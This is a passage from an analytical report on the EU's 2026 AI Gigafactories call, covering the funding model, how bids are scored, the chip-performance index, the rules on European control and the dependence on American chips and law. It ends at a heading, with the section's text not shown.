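The financial loss is small, because a share of five-year-old AI chips would not be worth much, but the loss of influence matters more. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* argues that contracts with private companies shift money and control away from public institutions. A customer that buys 15% of the hours can complain about poor service, but it has little say over who buys the other 85%. However, the call lets public representatives veto certain changes, such as a new owner, which an ordinary customer could not do.

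Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) extends the argument with the idea of the "de-risking state", a term coined by the economist Daniela Gabor. A government that designs its policy around what private investors need to make a profit may lose some of its ability to pursue its own aims. In the gigafactory scheme, the more a site struggles to find European customers, the more it will depend on large American cloud companies, whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. EuroHPC would find it hard to refuse them if the site would otherwise be half empty.

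Builders also have reason to dislike the model because they get the money late. At an 8% cost of capital, €400 million in quarterly payments over five years is worth about €329 million on the day the site opens and €293 million when EuroHPC signs the contract. In early guidance, EuroHPC JU told governments that the payments would total more than an upfront contribution, to cover the builder's financing costs, and that a builder could get money in advance against a bank guarantee. The final specifications instead apply the 17% limit to the purchase cost itself and start the payments when the site opens.

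On balance, the advance purchase is a sensible way to protect public money, but it does little to get seven very expensive sites built, because the EU pays only for what it receives. A consortium with rich owners and plenty of customers can wait for the money, but it also needs the EU least. The model would help most where the public contract was large enough for a bank to lend against, but for now only €1 billion of EU money is firm.

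One-fifth of the EU's €5 billion is a promise to buy computing time from sites that do not exist yet. The rest is an estimate of what the EU might buy later, if it has the money and the consortia spend enough on equipment to qualify. It is therefore misleading to say that the EU "unlocks" €5 billion. In its press release, EuroHPC JU used the word for the private money, saying public purchases would help "to unlock expected total private investment of more than €20 billion", which is at least a fair description of the intention.

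## What a winning bidder must build and how bids are scored

A Council of the EU draft of the 2026 law expected AI factories to have at most 25,000 processors. The full-size minimums for gigafactories, 75,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, are three and four times that number. The draft described computers with 25,000 processors as "only capable of developing middle-range AI models", but a medium gigafactory can open with 25,000 H100-equivalents.

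### Sites, power and experience

The site also needs a large power supply. EuroHPC JU measures this as IT load, the electrical capacity for the computing equipment, supported by working cooling and backup systems. For Phase 1 it gives only guide ranges of 15–30 megawatts (MW) for a medium site and 20–50 MW for a large one. In Phase 2 the minimum is 120 MW for a medium site and 150 MW for a large one. A site that drew 150 MW all year would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours, as much as several hundred thousand homes.

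A bidder has up to 300 pages to show that it can build all this. It needs evidence that it controls the land, that permits are in place or on the way, and that the grid operator will supply the power by Phase 2. The site must have two physically separate fibre connections and be able to run for about 48 to 72 hours without the grid.

The entry requirements for the companies themselves are much lower. The members of a bid need a combined average turnover above €200 million a year. In the past three years they must have built one data centre of at least 5 MW, run one of that size, and earned €5 million from selling data-centre services. A large gigafactory has thirty times the electrical load of a 5 MW data centre. EuroHPC gives marks for experience with similar facilities, but it does not exclude a group that has never built anything close to a gigafactory's size.

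Extra rules apply to linked sites. If all the sites are in one country, at least one must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2, and the EU buys computing time only from the largest. A project across several countries may include one site in each. One must reach 75,000, but the others can be smaller if fast fibre links them to the main site and they do useful work for it, such as backup. EuroHPC JU called these smaller sites "antennas" in its June slides.

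A site with 75,000 chips in one country and another with 50,000 elsewhere would together qualify as a large gigafactory, but it is less clear how EuroHPC JU would score them. In an annex on linked sites, EuroHPC JU counts only sites of full gigafactory size towards the marks for scale, and its worked example leaves out a third site with 20,000 chips. Under that rule, the project would count as 75,000 chips and get no Phase 2 marks for scale. Under the instructions for the application form, however, bidders must count every site eligible for public money, which would give 125,000.

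### Three layers of service

EuroHPC divides the services that a site must offer into three layers.

| Layer | What the user gets | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips, storage and networks, with tools for scheduling jobs | Experts who bring their own software |
| 2 | Layer 1 plus ready-made programming environments and tools for tracking training runs and models | Researchers and AI developers |
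| 3 | Finished AI models and services such as translation or document analysis, with safety filters and tools for checking compliance with EU law | Public authorities and small companies |

Public buyers pay the Layer 2 price for Layer 1, which has no price of its own, so a university that wants only the machines also pays for tools it may not use. Layer 3 must be available to public users when the site opens, and a bid without a clear plan for it loses many of its marks for service.

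Bidders quote the Layer 3 price per chip per hour, as they do for Layer 2, whereas commercial providers of AI models usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. A ministry cannot tell from an hourly price how many documents it can process, because that depends on how efficiently the operator runs the model. Two bidders could quote the same price and deliver very different amounts of work. The experts can consider this efficiency when they mark the quality of the services, but the price score does not include it.

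### How EuroHPC compares different chips

Bidders may use chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google or any other maker that meets the rules, so EuroHPC needs a common unit. It gives each type of chip an index score, with the Nvidia H100 at 1.00, and multiplies the number of chips by that score. The result determines whether a site is large enough and how many marks it earns for scale. EuroHPC also divides each bidder's price by the index score.

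The score combines how fast a chip reads numbers from its memory and how fast it calculates with them. Both speeds depend on the numbers' precision. A 32-bit number is more exact than a 4-bit one, but it takes up eight times as much space and takes longer to process. AI models still work well with less exact numbers, so developers have moved towards fewer bits to save time and money.

For each level of precision, EuroHPC JU calculates:

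memory limit = memory bandwidth × operations per byte × 1,000

combined speed = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ memory limit + 1 ÷ calculation speed)

The operations per byte are 0.125 for 32-bit numbers, 0.25 for 16-bit, 0.5 for 8-bit and 1 for 4-bit. The second line adds the time a chip spends on memory to the time it spends on calculation, so a chip that is very fast at one but slow at the other gets a low result.

The factor of 1,000 comes from a "memory efficiency factor" of 0.001. EuroHPC JU explains this as the small share of memory bandwidth that chips use in practice, but the formula divides by it, so bandwidth counts a thousand times more. This is equivalent to assuming that a chip reuses each byte about a thousand times before it needs another. Without some such factor, memory would determine almost the whole score.

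Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. The table below gives Nvidia's published calculation speeds for the chip, in trillions of operations per second.

| Precision | Weight | Calculation speed | Memory limit | Combined speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5% | 67 | 419 | 57.8 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 989 | 838 | 453.5 |
| 8-bit | 37.5% | 1,979 | 1,675 | 907.2 |
| 4-bit | 22.5% | 0 | 3,350 | 0 |

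Multiplying each combined speed by its weight and adding the results gives 501.8. EuroHPC JU states the baseline as 501.08, probably because someone swapped the last two digits of 501.80. EuroHPC's scores for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip support this, since they can be reproduced only with 501.8. If a bidder's chip is not on EuroHPC's list and the bidder has to calculate its score from the printed baseline, the error raises that score by about 0.14%.

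A bigger problem for such a bidder is that EuroHPC JU asks for speeds that a chip can sustain under full load, but the H100 baseline matches Nvidia's theoretical maximum. Anyone who followed the instruction would compare one chip's sustained speed with another's theoretical maximum.

### Why newer chips score so well

The H100 cannot calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, so it scores zero on 4-bit performance, which carries 22.5% of the weight. Newer chips can, so any points they earn there add to their lead over the H100.

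Nvidia's earlier specifications for Rubin, which Wccftech reproduced, gave a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the same figure. With these specifications, the formula gives Rubin a total of about 3,649, or 7.27 times the H100's. About 42% of that total comes from 4-bit arithmetic. If EuroHPC left out 4-bit numbers, Rubin would score about 4.2 times the H100, and a large site would need about 23,600 Rubin chips instead of 13,800 to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents.

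Including 4-bit arithmetic makes sense because it makes finished models much cheaper to run, and NVIDIA also publishes a 4-bit speed for training. But many developers still train in 16-bit, where Rubin calculates only about four times as fast as the H100. For them, a site with 13,800 Rubin chips would be equivalent to about 56,000 H100s by calculation speed, or 70,000 if memory is counted as in EuroHPC's formula.

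The formula does not always favour the newest product. It weights 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point performance separately, and Rubin is much slower than the H100 at 8-bit integer operations. On EuroHPC's list, Nvidia's B300 chip scores 3.02 alone but 4.55 as part of the GB300 rack. This gap is hard to explain, because the rack uses essentially the same chip and Rubin's scores alone and in a rack are almost identical. EuroHPC JU does not list the input figures, so bidders cannot easily check the scores.

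Vendors can change their specifications too. NVIDIA now puts Rubin's bandwidth at 19.2 terabytes per second, which would lower the chip's score to about 6.7. EuroHPC JU calls its list indicative and its method binding, so it could arguably use either number. The lower score would add about 1,100 chips to the minimum for a large site.

### What the minimums mean in current hardware

The minimum sizes below are based on EuroHPC's score of 7.26 for a Rubin chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 of them.

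| | H100-equivalents | Rubin chips | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium site, Phase 1 | 25,000 | about 3,400 | 48 |
| Medium site, Phase 2 | 75,000 | about 10,300 | 144 |
| Large site, Phase 1 | 40,000 | about 5,500 | 77 |
| Large site, Phase 2 | 100,000 | about 13,800 | 192 |

In February 2025 the Commission promised that each site would have around 100,000 of the latest chips. A large gigafactory can now meet the requirement with about a seventh of that number. At their full minimum size, all seven sites together would need about 82,600 Rubin chips, fewer than the Commission originally promised for one site.

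Blackwell was Nvidia's newest generation when the promise was made in 2025, so it is a fairer basis for comparison than a chip that was not yet on sale. On EuroHPC's scale, 100,000 Blackwell B200 chips equal 320,000 H100-equivalents. Even by that measure, the minimum for a large site is less than a third of what the promise implied.

The law's preamble refers to the number of the most advanced processors, but EuroHPC set the minimum as an amount of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. This fixes the requirement at the technology of 2022, so it becomes easier to meet with every new generation of chips. A large gigafactory could have fewer physical chips than JUPITER, which has roughly 24,000 chips of the H100's generation. EuroHPC can reasonably argue that users need computing power rather than a particular number of chips. Counting in H100-equivalents also lets it compare sites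 with different hardware.

The power requirement did not shrink in the same way. NVIDIA says a 100 MW site using its power-saving design can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. At that rate, the 13,800 chips of a minimum large site need about 34 MW, less than a quarter of the required 150 MW. A medium site needs about 26 MW, compared with the required 120 MW. The requirements better fit the older H100 generation, since 150 MW for 100,000 chips is 1.5 kW per chip, roughly what an H100 needs with its share of the server and network.

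A consortium that filled 150 MW with Rubin chips would have 60,000 of them, or more than 430,000 H100-equivalents. A consortium that wanted only the computing minimum could ask for a lower electrical load, which EuroHPC JU accepts if the bidder justifies it. The computing minimum is therefore a poor guide to how large the sites will be. For comparison, NVIDIA is working on a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips, twice the minimum for a large gigafactory.

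### From quality marks to a final score

Experts first mark the quality of each bid. Technical quality counts for 40% of this score, impact for 20% and finance for 40%.

Of the 100 technical marks, 24 are for the location, the power supply and the computing equipment. Another 15 are for services and security, and 15 are for results on standard tests of how fast the system trains and runs AI models. The rest are for the consortium's experience (12), sustainability (10), and the concept, the work plan and the supply chain (8 each). Bidders must submit test results for machines they have not yet installed, so the experts will mostly be scoring forecasts.

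Impact consists of 60 marks for the contribution to European technology and independence, and 40 for the effect on European AI companies, researchers and skills. Finance consists of 40 marks for the financial plan, 25 each for firm commitments from investors and the business model, and 10 for risk management.

A bid must score at least 60 marks in each of the three areas and meet a separate minimum on each of the 16 items. The item minimums in each area add up to exactly 60, so a bid that meets them all also meets the threshold for each area. A bid with full marks on every other item would still fail if it scored 9 of the 15 marks for test results, where the minimum is 10.

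EuroHPC then combines quality with two other scores:

final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and services + 0.25 × price

According to EuroHPC JU, these weights had not yet been decided in June. They did not change when the deadline for medium sites was extended in November, since EuroHPC JU stated that the published documents still applied.

| | Share of final score | Minimum to stay in the competition |
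|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 20% | 60 of 100 |
| Impact | 10% | 60 of 100 |
| Finance | 20% | 60 of 100 |
| Scale | 12.5% | the minimum site, which earns 10 of 50 |
| Services | 12.5% | none |
| Price | 25% | none |

The marks for scale depend on the lot. A large site gets 5 marks for 40,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1, rising steadily to 25 for 70,000. In Phase 2, it gets 5 marks for 100,000 and 25 for 200,000. A medium site gets full marks for 50,000 in Phase 1 and 100,000 in Phase 2. Capacity above these maximums earns no extra marks.

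For the price score, EuroHPC divides each hourly price per chip by the chip's index score. It then averages the two layers, weighting them equally for a medium site and 60 to 40 for a large one. The cheapest bid gets 100 marks and the others get proportionally less, so a bid at twice the lowest price gets 50.

Price can matter more than you would expect from its 25% weight. Every surviving bid has a quality score between 60 and 100, so quality can separate two bids by at most 20 points in the final score, and most serious bids will be closer than that. The price score has no minimum. A bidder that charges twice as much as the cheapest loses 12.5 points, which it could make up only with 25 more quality marks.

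### A large bid worked through

Suppose a consortium bids for a large site with 55,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 150,000 in Phase 2, using Rubin chips. The experts give it 85 for technical quality, 70 for impact and 80 for finance:

quality = 0.4 × 85 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 80

The marks for scale come from the two formulas for large sites:

Phase 1 = 55,000 ÷ 1,500 − 65 ÷ 3 = 15

Phase 2 = 0.0002 × 150,000 − 15 = 15

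With 40 of the 50 marks for services, the consortium has 70 for scale and services together.

The bidder charges €9.80 per chip per hour for Layer 2 and €13.43 for Layer 3. Each chip counts as 7.26 H100-equivalents, so these prices come to €1.35 and €1.85 per H100-equivalent per hour, with a weighted average of €1.55. If the cheapest rival charges €1.40, the bidder's price score is 100 × 1.40 ÷ 1.55, or 90.3.

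final score = 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 90.3 = 80.1

Now suppose the cheapest rival offers only the minimum site, with equally good services and slightly better marks for quality.

| | First bid | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, Phase 1 | 55,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents, Phase 2 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Quality | 80 | 86 |
| Scale | 30 | 10 |
| Services | 40 | 40 |
| Price | 90.3 | 100 |
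| Final score | 80.1 | 80.5 |

The rival wins even though its site is a third smaller in Phase 2. Adding computing capacity is an expensive way to earn points. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents adds 5 points to the final score and takes about 13,800 more Rubin chips, which would cost €1.4 billion at the €100,000 per chip assumed earlier.

A bidder could gain the same 5 points by cutting its price from €1.50 to €1.20, if that made it the cheapest. The public buyers spend a fixed sum, so the bidder would still receive €80 million a year in Phase 1 but would have to deliver 25% more hours. Those extra hours would be worth about €20 million a year if it could sell them to someone else at €1.50. The comparison is rough, because extra chips can also bring in money and a low first price carries over into the contracts for Phase 2. Still, bidders have a stronger reason to offer cheap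 public hours than to build very large sites. EuroHPC may reject prices that are too low to be credible, so this is good for the public buyers as long as it spots them.

### When the highest score is not enough

A bid cannot win, whatever its score, without the host government's firm commitment for Phase 1, and a government may limit its money to the best bid on its territory. If two bids from one country ranked first and second among the large sites and that government had committed to fund only one, the second would drop out, and the three contracts would go to the bids ranked first, third and fourth.

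This condition also spreads the sites across Europe. The formula gives no marks for geographical balance, although projects involving several countries can earn more marks for impact. Five countries offered to host large sites and five to host medium ones. If each finances one site and has at least one acceptable bid, only two countries in the first group and one in the second can lose on score. Much of the competition may therefore be between consortia within the same country.

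In guidance issued before the call, EuroHPC JU wrote that member states "will not have any role in the evaluation and selection process". One reason is state aid law, under which it matters whether a government itself chose the company that receives public money. Governments do not score the bids, but they do have a part in the decision. The executive director of EuroHPC draws up the ranking and may suggest departures from the experts' list. The Governing Board then makes the final choice. EuroHPC JU lists its members as the Commission, 38 Participating States and three private members.

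Bids that pass all the minimums but get no contract go on a reserve list for each lot. The lists last 12 months, and the Governing Board can extend them by up to 12 more for consortia that agree to keep their offers open. If the Board approves the lists in early 2027, they would expire in early 2028 without an extension, only weeks after money from the next EU budget could first become available. They may therefore be useful only if the Board extends them.

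If more EU money becomes available, EuroHPC JU will offer contracts in order of final score across both lots. If the extra sum is between €100 million and €200 million, it will go to the next medium site instead, because it would not cover a large one.

Combining the lots in this way favours medium sites. A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 100,000 in Phase 2 gets all 50 marks for scale as a medium site but fewer than 17 as a large one, which lowers its final score by more than 8 points. A large site could lose its place on the reserve list to a smaller, otherwise equal one because it entered the harder lot.

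### What the scoring rewards and what it neglects

The scoring favours a consortium with sound finances, new chips and a low price for public users. These are sensible criteria for a company that must build an expensive site and run it for years. Finance has twice the weight of impact, which is understandable when private investors have to provide all the money upfront. The scoring also encourages large bidders to install equipment early, since one mark takes 1,500 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 but 5,000 in Phase 2.

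Use of the sites by European developers counts for much less. The 40 impact marks for the European AI ecosystem, which also cover skills, industry, science and links to AI factories, are worth 4% of the final score. The business model is worth another 5%, and the experts' assessment of it includes whether the site will "progressively serve a broad and inclusive spectrum" of European users. The numerical part of the formula does not take into account who rents the chips left over by the public sector.

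The finance marks may even work against small European customers. EuroHPC asks bidders to show demand through letters of intent or contracts, and this requirement does not distinguish European customers from others. One contract with a hyperscaler could fill most of a site and satisfy a bank, while fifty start-ups would be harder to sign up and less certain to pay. A bidder that chose the hyperscaler would lose some marks for impact but could gain at least as many for finance.

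In March 2026 the advocacy group EAIF (2026) had asked for stronger access rules that would reserve capacity for European organisations, with priority for start-ups, smaller companies and research institutions, and admit others only with prior approval. EuroHPC guarantees access only to the hours that the public buys. For the rest, it relies on the bidders' plans and on screening users. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood wrote that gigafactories "seem more like a public subsidy for private enterprise" than a traditional public resource, and the scoring does little to address that criticism for the hours outside the public share.

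Actual use is hard to score before a site exists, and a bidder could easily fill a plan with promised start-ups. EuroHPC could have given marks for the share of capacity that a bidder makes a binding commitment to offer European customers, as it does for the number of chips. It may still be able to set a target later, because Phase 2 funding depends on whether a consortium has met the objectives in its contract.

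## The rules on European control and the reliance on American chips

The call defines sovereignty as control over the sites and mastery of key technologies. EuroHPC has firm rules on who leads a site and where it is located, but for technology it mostly asks for plans. A gigafactory can therefore satisfy the rules while running on American chips and renting most of them to an American company.

### Who has to be European

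Every bidding group needs a Coordinator, a company or public body that is incorporated in the EU and under European control. The Coordinator must lead the project, and EuroHPC JU does not allow it to be a mere "administrative intermediary". Control covers majority ownership, as well as vetoes, board seats, loans and commercial contracts if they give an outsider decisive influence. The rules count the influence of several foreign companies together. An EU validation service checks the Coordinator's ownership, which must remain European for the whole contract.

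The rest of the group does not have to pass this test. If the bidders set up a joint company, the Coordinator can be either that company or one of its shareholders, and EuroHPC JU sets no minimum stake for the shareholder. In theory, a European firm with a 20% stake could lead a venture mostly owned by foreign companies, as long as those companies gave it real power to decide.

The host company, which operates the site, must be established in an EU country, and the site must be in the EU. The eligibility rules don't restrict who owns the host, so the Irish or German subsidiary of an American company could qualify. Similarly, a consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to a company established outside the EU, but it may use a foreign-owned company established inside the EU. Engineers whom a foreign parent company temporarily transfers to Europe count as the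 contractor's own staff. The bidder would still have to convince the experts that none of this weakens EU jurisdiction over the site.

Staff of the host or the Coordinator must carry out critical work, such as system administration, maintenance and disaster recovery, on EU territory. Data from core operations, including logs and metadata, must also stay in the EU under the jurisdiction of a member state. EuroHPC JU wants the site to be "immune" from foreign laws that apply across borders. A weaker passage protects data only from the courts and security services of "ineligible third countries", and the United States is listed as eligible. Other passages refer to non-EU laws in general, so EuroHPC JU probably means to include American law, but the wording is ambiguous.

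A Public Governance Body oversees each site. It must approve any substantial change to the site's ownership, finances or legal structure, and any major change of purpose. It must also approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU customer that might raise concerns about the EU's security or autonomy. The site's operator does the first screening, so the body depends partly on the operator to notice which customers are a concern. If the body finds the screening too weak, it may "suggest" additional measures.

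EuroHPC JU checks the Coordinator and the location before the experts score a bid, and rejects any group that fails. It leaves most of the other rules, including those on data, operations and screening, to the scoring stage. A bid that openly ignored these rules could still be rejected, but in practice the experts will judge how well each bidder meets them.

Bidders gain little by exceeding the minimum for European technology and autonomy. The 60 impact marks for these are worth 6% of the final score, and a bid needs 35 of them to stay in the competition. A bid with all 60 scores only 2.5 points more than one with 35, about what a bidder would lose by charging 11% more than the cheapest rival. The technical marks also reward secure European operation, among many other things.

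### How American companies can take part

Companies from 37 countries and territories outside the EU may join a bidding group. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, qualify automatically, as do countries with certain technology agreements with the EU. One such agreement is Pax Silica, an initiative on AI and chip supply chains. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) describes it as US-led. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU joined in June, about five weeks before the call opened.

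EuroHPC JU says it opened the call so widely because what is needed to set up and run a gigafactory "might not be fully available in the EU market". It adds that this sets no precedent for later tenders.

American companies can also take part as customers. EuroHPC JU gives hyperscalers as an example of an anchor customer, a large customer whose advance commitment helps a site raise finance. An anchor customer may run its part of the site independently and sell services from it to its own users. Those services are exempt from the call's conditions on sovereignty and on keeping data in the EU, but EU law, including data protection rules, still applies to them.

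The two remaining safeguards require the operator to prevent leaks and unauthorised access in the shared infrastructure, and to screen the final users of the whole site, including the customers of a hyperscaler that rents part of it. The screening will be hard to reconcile with the hyperscaler's independence, because a cloud company may have thousands of customers whose names it does not want to share with an operator that also competes with it. EuroHPC JU does not explain how the screening would work.

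Anchor customers can take any share of a site. Bidders only need a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for bringing in more European users over time, and each consortium proposes its own timetable.

The rules on software are also gradual. EuroHPC JU expects each site to be running a European-controlled software stack by the fourth year after opening. The stack is the programs between the chips and the user, such as the cloud platform, the job scheduler and the tools for training models. A site that opened at the end of 2028 could wait until the end of 2032, a year before its first public contract ran out. The stack may not be compulsory, since the marking criteria call it an "elective development". Even with the stack, the software would not be fully European, because the programs that let other software use an Nvidia chip come from Nvidia.

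### Where the chips come from

EuroHPC JU lists eleven chips and systems with their performance scores. Eight are from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google, all American companies. Bidders are only "encouraged" to use European chips, and only by the expansion phase, if they consider the chips mature and competitive enough.

*AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a Commission presentation from early July, put Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at around 100%. Nearly every AI chip and rack in European data centres comes from a few suppliers outside the EU. Ceccarelli warned of export controls, supply disruptions and prices that Europe cannot influence. Four weeks later the Commission opened a call that will increase the number of these chips in Europe, because no European supplier sells comparable ones.

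To address the supply problem, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) describes the letters as a follow-up to the trade deal between the EU and the United States, meant to give consortia "seamless access" to hardware. Bidders may buy from suppliers in Europe or in "likeminded countries". The German broadcaster DW reported that the three companies had signed letters to provide chips to the projects, but BTW Media pointed out that the letters are neither orders nor guarantees of delivery. The letters also match the chip list poorly, since Qualcomm has no product on it and Google, which does, signed no letter.

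The EU is trying to reduce its dependence on American technology, but it has also promised Washington to buy more of it. Under the trade deal, the Commission announced in July 2025 that Europe would buy €40 billion of American AI chips, according to Akin's *EU Pledges to Buy €40 Billion of US AI Chips* (2025). The gigafactories are an obvious place to put some of them. But even if all seven sites together spent the €29.4 billion on equipment that would earn the full EU contribution, and spent all of it on American chips, they would fall more than €10 billion short of the pledge.

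### European chips arrive too late for the first phase

The EU has a plan for its own AI chips. Under the scheme Ceccarelli presented, European designers compete on the same tests, and the best go on to build complete racks for customers.

| Stage | EU money | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip demonstrators | €10 million | Up to ten projects build working boards around chips that they have already designed, and test them |
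| Complete racks | about €60 million | The best performers develop full systems, for example four groups with €15 million each |
| Testing and purchase | €70 million | AI factories and European cloud companies test the systems and buy pilot clusters |

The projects are due to start in early 2027 and take about 42 months, so the pilot clusters would be finished around mid-2030. Because the first phase of a gigafactory has to be running by about the end of 2028, European racks could at best supply part of a late expansion. Even then, the consortium would have to rely on a product with a very short track record.

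With national contributions, public funding could reach only €280 million, less than half of the €590 million in equipment that one medium gigafactory needs in its first phase to receive the full EU amount. The chip's designer must be established in the EU and own the design, but any commercial factory can make the chip. A chip designed in France and manufactured in Taiwan would qualify, even though a blockade or an export rule could stop it from arriving.

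Cytera (2026) argued in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, that Europe should support AI computing rather than build a "semiconductor fortress". The EU is in effect doing this in the first phase. It is less clear whether gigafactories will buy European chips once those chips exist. EuroHPC JU gives some marks for European technology but does not require anyone to reserve space for it, and a consortium whose lenders want a proven product will probably choose Nvidia again.

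### What American law can and cannot reach

Export controls apply to goods, and the United States claims authority over American chips even after they have left the country. It can therefore require a licence for their sale to Europe, for resale elsewhere and for some related software. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The rule largely exempted ten EU members but not the other 17. Those 17 include Czechia, Greece, Poland and Portugal, which are among the ten countries that could now host a gigafactory. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

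A similar rule could keep a site from getting new chips, spare parts or updates, but the consortium could go on using the chips it had already installed until they failed or became obsolete. The danger is therefore greatest for the expansion, because a consortium would buy those chips in 2029 or later. The letters of intent offer little protection, since AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have to obey their own government whatever they have told the Commission. Keeping American companies out of the consortium would not help either, because an all-European group with Nvidia chips would be just as exposed.

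Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it holds or controls, wherever the data is stored. This includes data on a server in Munich run by an American cloud company, or by its European subsidiary if the parent can get at the data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, obliged American communications providers to help intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages. EU data protection law restricts such transfers, so a provider could face conflicting legal obligations.

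These laws give the United States no claim on the building or on the data of other tenants. The CLOUD Act generally does not reach a European operator with no American business, even if all its chips come from Nvidia, because a chip maker does not normally hold the data that customers process on its chips. Encryption also helps protect data if only the customer has the key, though a model usually has to work with decrypted data.

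EuroHPC's control rules help against foreign data requests but offer almost no protection from export controls. European chips would reduce the risk from export controls, but they would not protect data from foreign requests.

### The critics and the answers to them

European AI companies had raised the issue of hyperscalers before the call opened. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter of 2 March from the European AI Forum (EAIF), asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler had a dominant or controlling position. The EAIF, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies and also wanted capacity reserved for European users, warned that Europe would otherwise spend billions on "reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome".

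The forum relied on a clause in the EuroHPC regulation that restricts or excludes foreign companies whose participation would harm the EU's interests, autonomy or security. But the same paragraph, which EuroHPC reproduced in its guidance for governments, adds that such restrictions should not "in principle" apply to countries with a gigafactory cooperation agreement. The call counts Pax Silica and the EU's trade and technology councils as such agreements, so the exception covers the United States. The clause would have supported a stricter call, but EuroHPC interpreted it in a way that gave it little effect.

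The forum got about half of what it wanted on control. A hyperscaler cannot be the Coordinator but can be a large shareholder, and EuroHPC did not adopt the mandatory check for structural dependence that the forum proposed. The forum got less of what it wanted on access, because the sites are open to users worldwide.

Open Future warned in its September analysis that the sites could come to depend on large American cloud companies. This is plausible, because ordinary data centres already rely on them as customers. The Commission's impact assessment for the planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which Open Future cites, found that operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

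EuroHPC argues that large early customers make the sites viable and that European users can follow. This is a serious argument, since an empty gigafactory would do nothing for European sovereignty, but it is separate from the argument about missing technology. The lack of European chips explains why a site has to buy from Nvidia, but not why an American tenant should be exempt from the data rules, since European companies already run data centres and sell cloud services. The exemption is a concession to secure finance, and EuroHPC could have limited it, for instance with a maximum share that fell over time.

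Open Future's second objection is that, by building very large sites ahead of demand, the EU is betting that European AI will need this kind and scale of computing, and is pushing it in that direction. This objection would hold even without hyperscalers. The phases partly address it, because a consortium can start well below full size, but they also make the early choices more important. Ellen Strålberg of the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, warned of a lock-in effect when she spoke to Mehammer (2026) for *Europas KI-gigafabrikker kan bli avhengige av USA* ("Europe's AI gigafactories may become dependent on the US").

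By the time the European software stack is due, users will have spent up to four years writing programs for whatever the site offered first. EuroHPC JU asks bidders to use open-source software and open standards as far as possible, which makes a later switch easier, and a site that used them from the start would have much less to switch.

### A site with an American main tenant

The call does not forbid an American cloud company from reserving most of a gigafactory's capacity. Suppose a large gigafactory has 40,000 H100-equivalents in its first phase, and public buyers have 15% of the capacity, as in the earlier example at €1.50 an hour. An American cloud company could sign up for 60%, or 24,000 H100-equivalents, and the consortium could sell the remaining 25% itself.

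| | Who controls it | Limits on the American tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The consortium, under a European Coordinator | It cannot take over the site without the Public Governance Body's approval |
| Chips | The consortium owns them, and the tenant decides what runs on its 60% | The operator must screen the tenant's users |
| Data | The operator protects the data of the site and its public users, and the tenant is responsible for its own customers' data | EU law applies, but the call's data rules do not |
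| Spare capacity | The consortium decides who gets the unsold 25%, and the tenant controls any idle chips in its own part | The consortium must follow its plan for attracting more European users |

Suppose two hospitals in the host country use this site. The first gets its computing hours from the public share, so the call's rules require the operator to protect its data from foreign access. The second rents the same kind of chip in the same building from the American cloud company. An American court could order that company to hand over the second hospital's data, just as it could if the hospital used one of the company's own data centres.

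If the public buyers needed more computing for a large training run, they could ask for the unsold quarter. They could not use chips that the tenant had booked and left idle unless the tenant agreed. The tenant might also want the unsold quarter, and a consortium with loans to repay would find it hard to refuse a second contract with a reliable customer.

The tenant's influence would come from its spending. If everyone paid €1.50, the tenant would pay about €315 million a year, four times as much as the public buyers. Even without owning any shares, it could threaten to leave, ask for lower prices or insist on the chips and software that suited its services.

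Under the call's definition, commercial links can confer control. If the joint company were its own Coordinator, the EU validation service could ask whether a customer with 60% of the site had decisive influence over the company. A consortium could probably avoid the question by naming a European shareholder as Coordinator, because the service would then check who controls that shareholder, not who pays most of the site's bills.

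## Bidders and postponed deadlines, August to December 2026

When the call opened, bidders had 15 weeks to prepare. EuroHPC then postponed the deadline twice, giving groups bidding for a large site 18 weeks in total and those bidding for a medium site 27.

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| After the first change, reported on 22 October | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
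| After the second change, on 5 November | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

EuroHPC JU made the second change so that every government could finish its budget procedure and confirm its funding. It also discarded every bid in the submission system, finished or not, for both lots, citing only "technical reasons". Bidders for large sites had to enter everything again through a new link, four weeks before their deadline. The call documents stayed the same, so bidders could reuse what they had written.

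### The report that no bids had arrived

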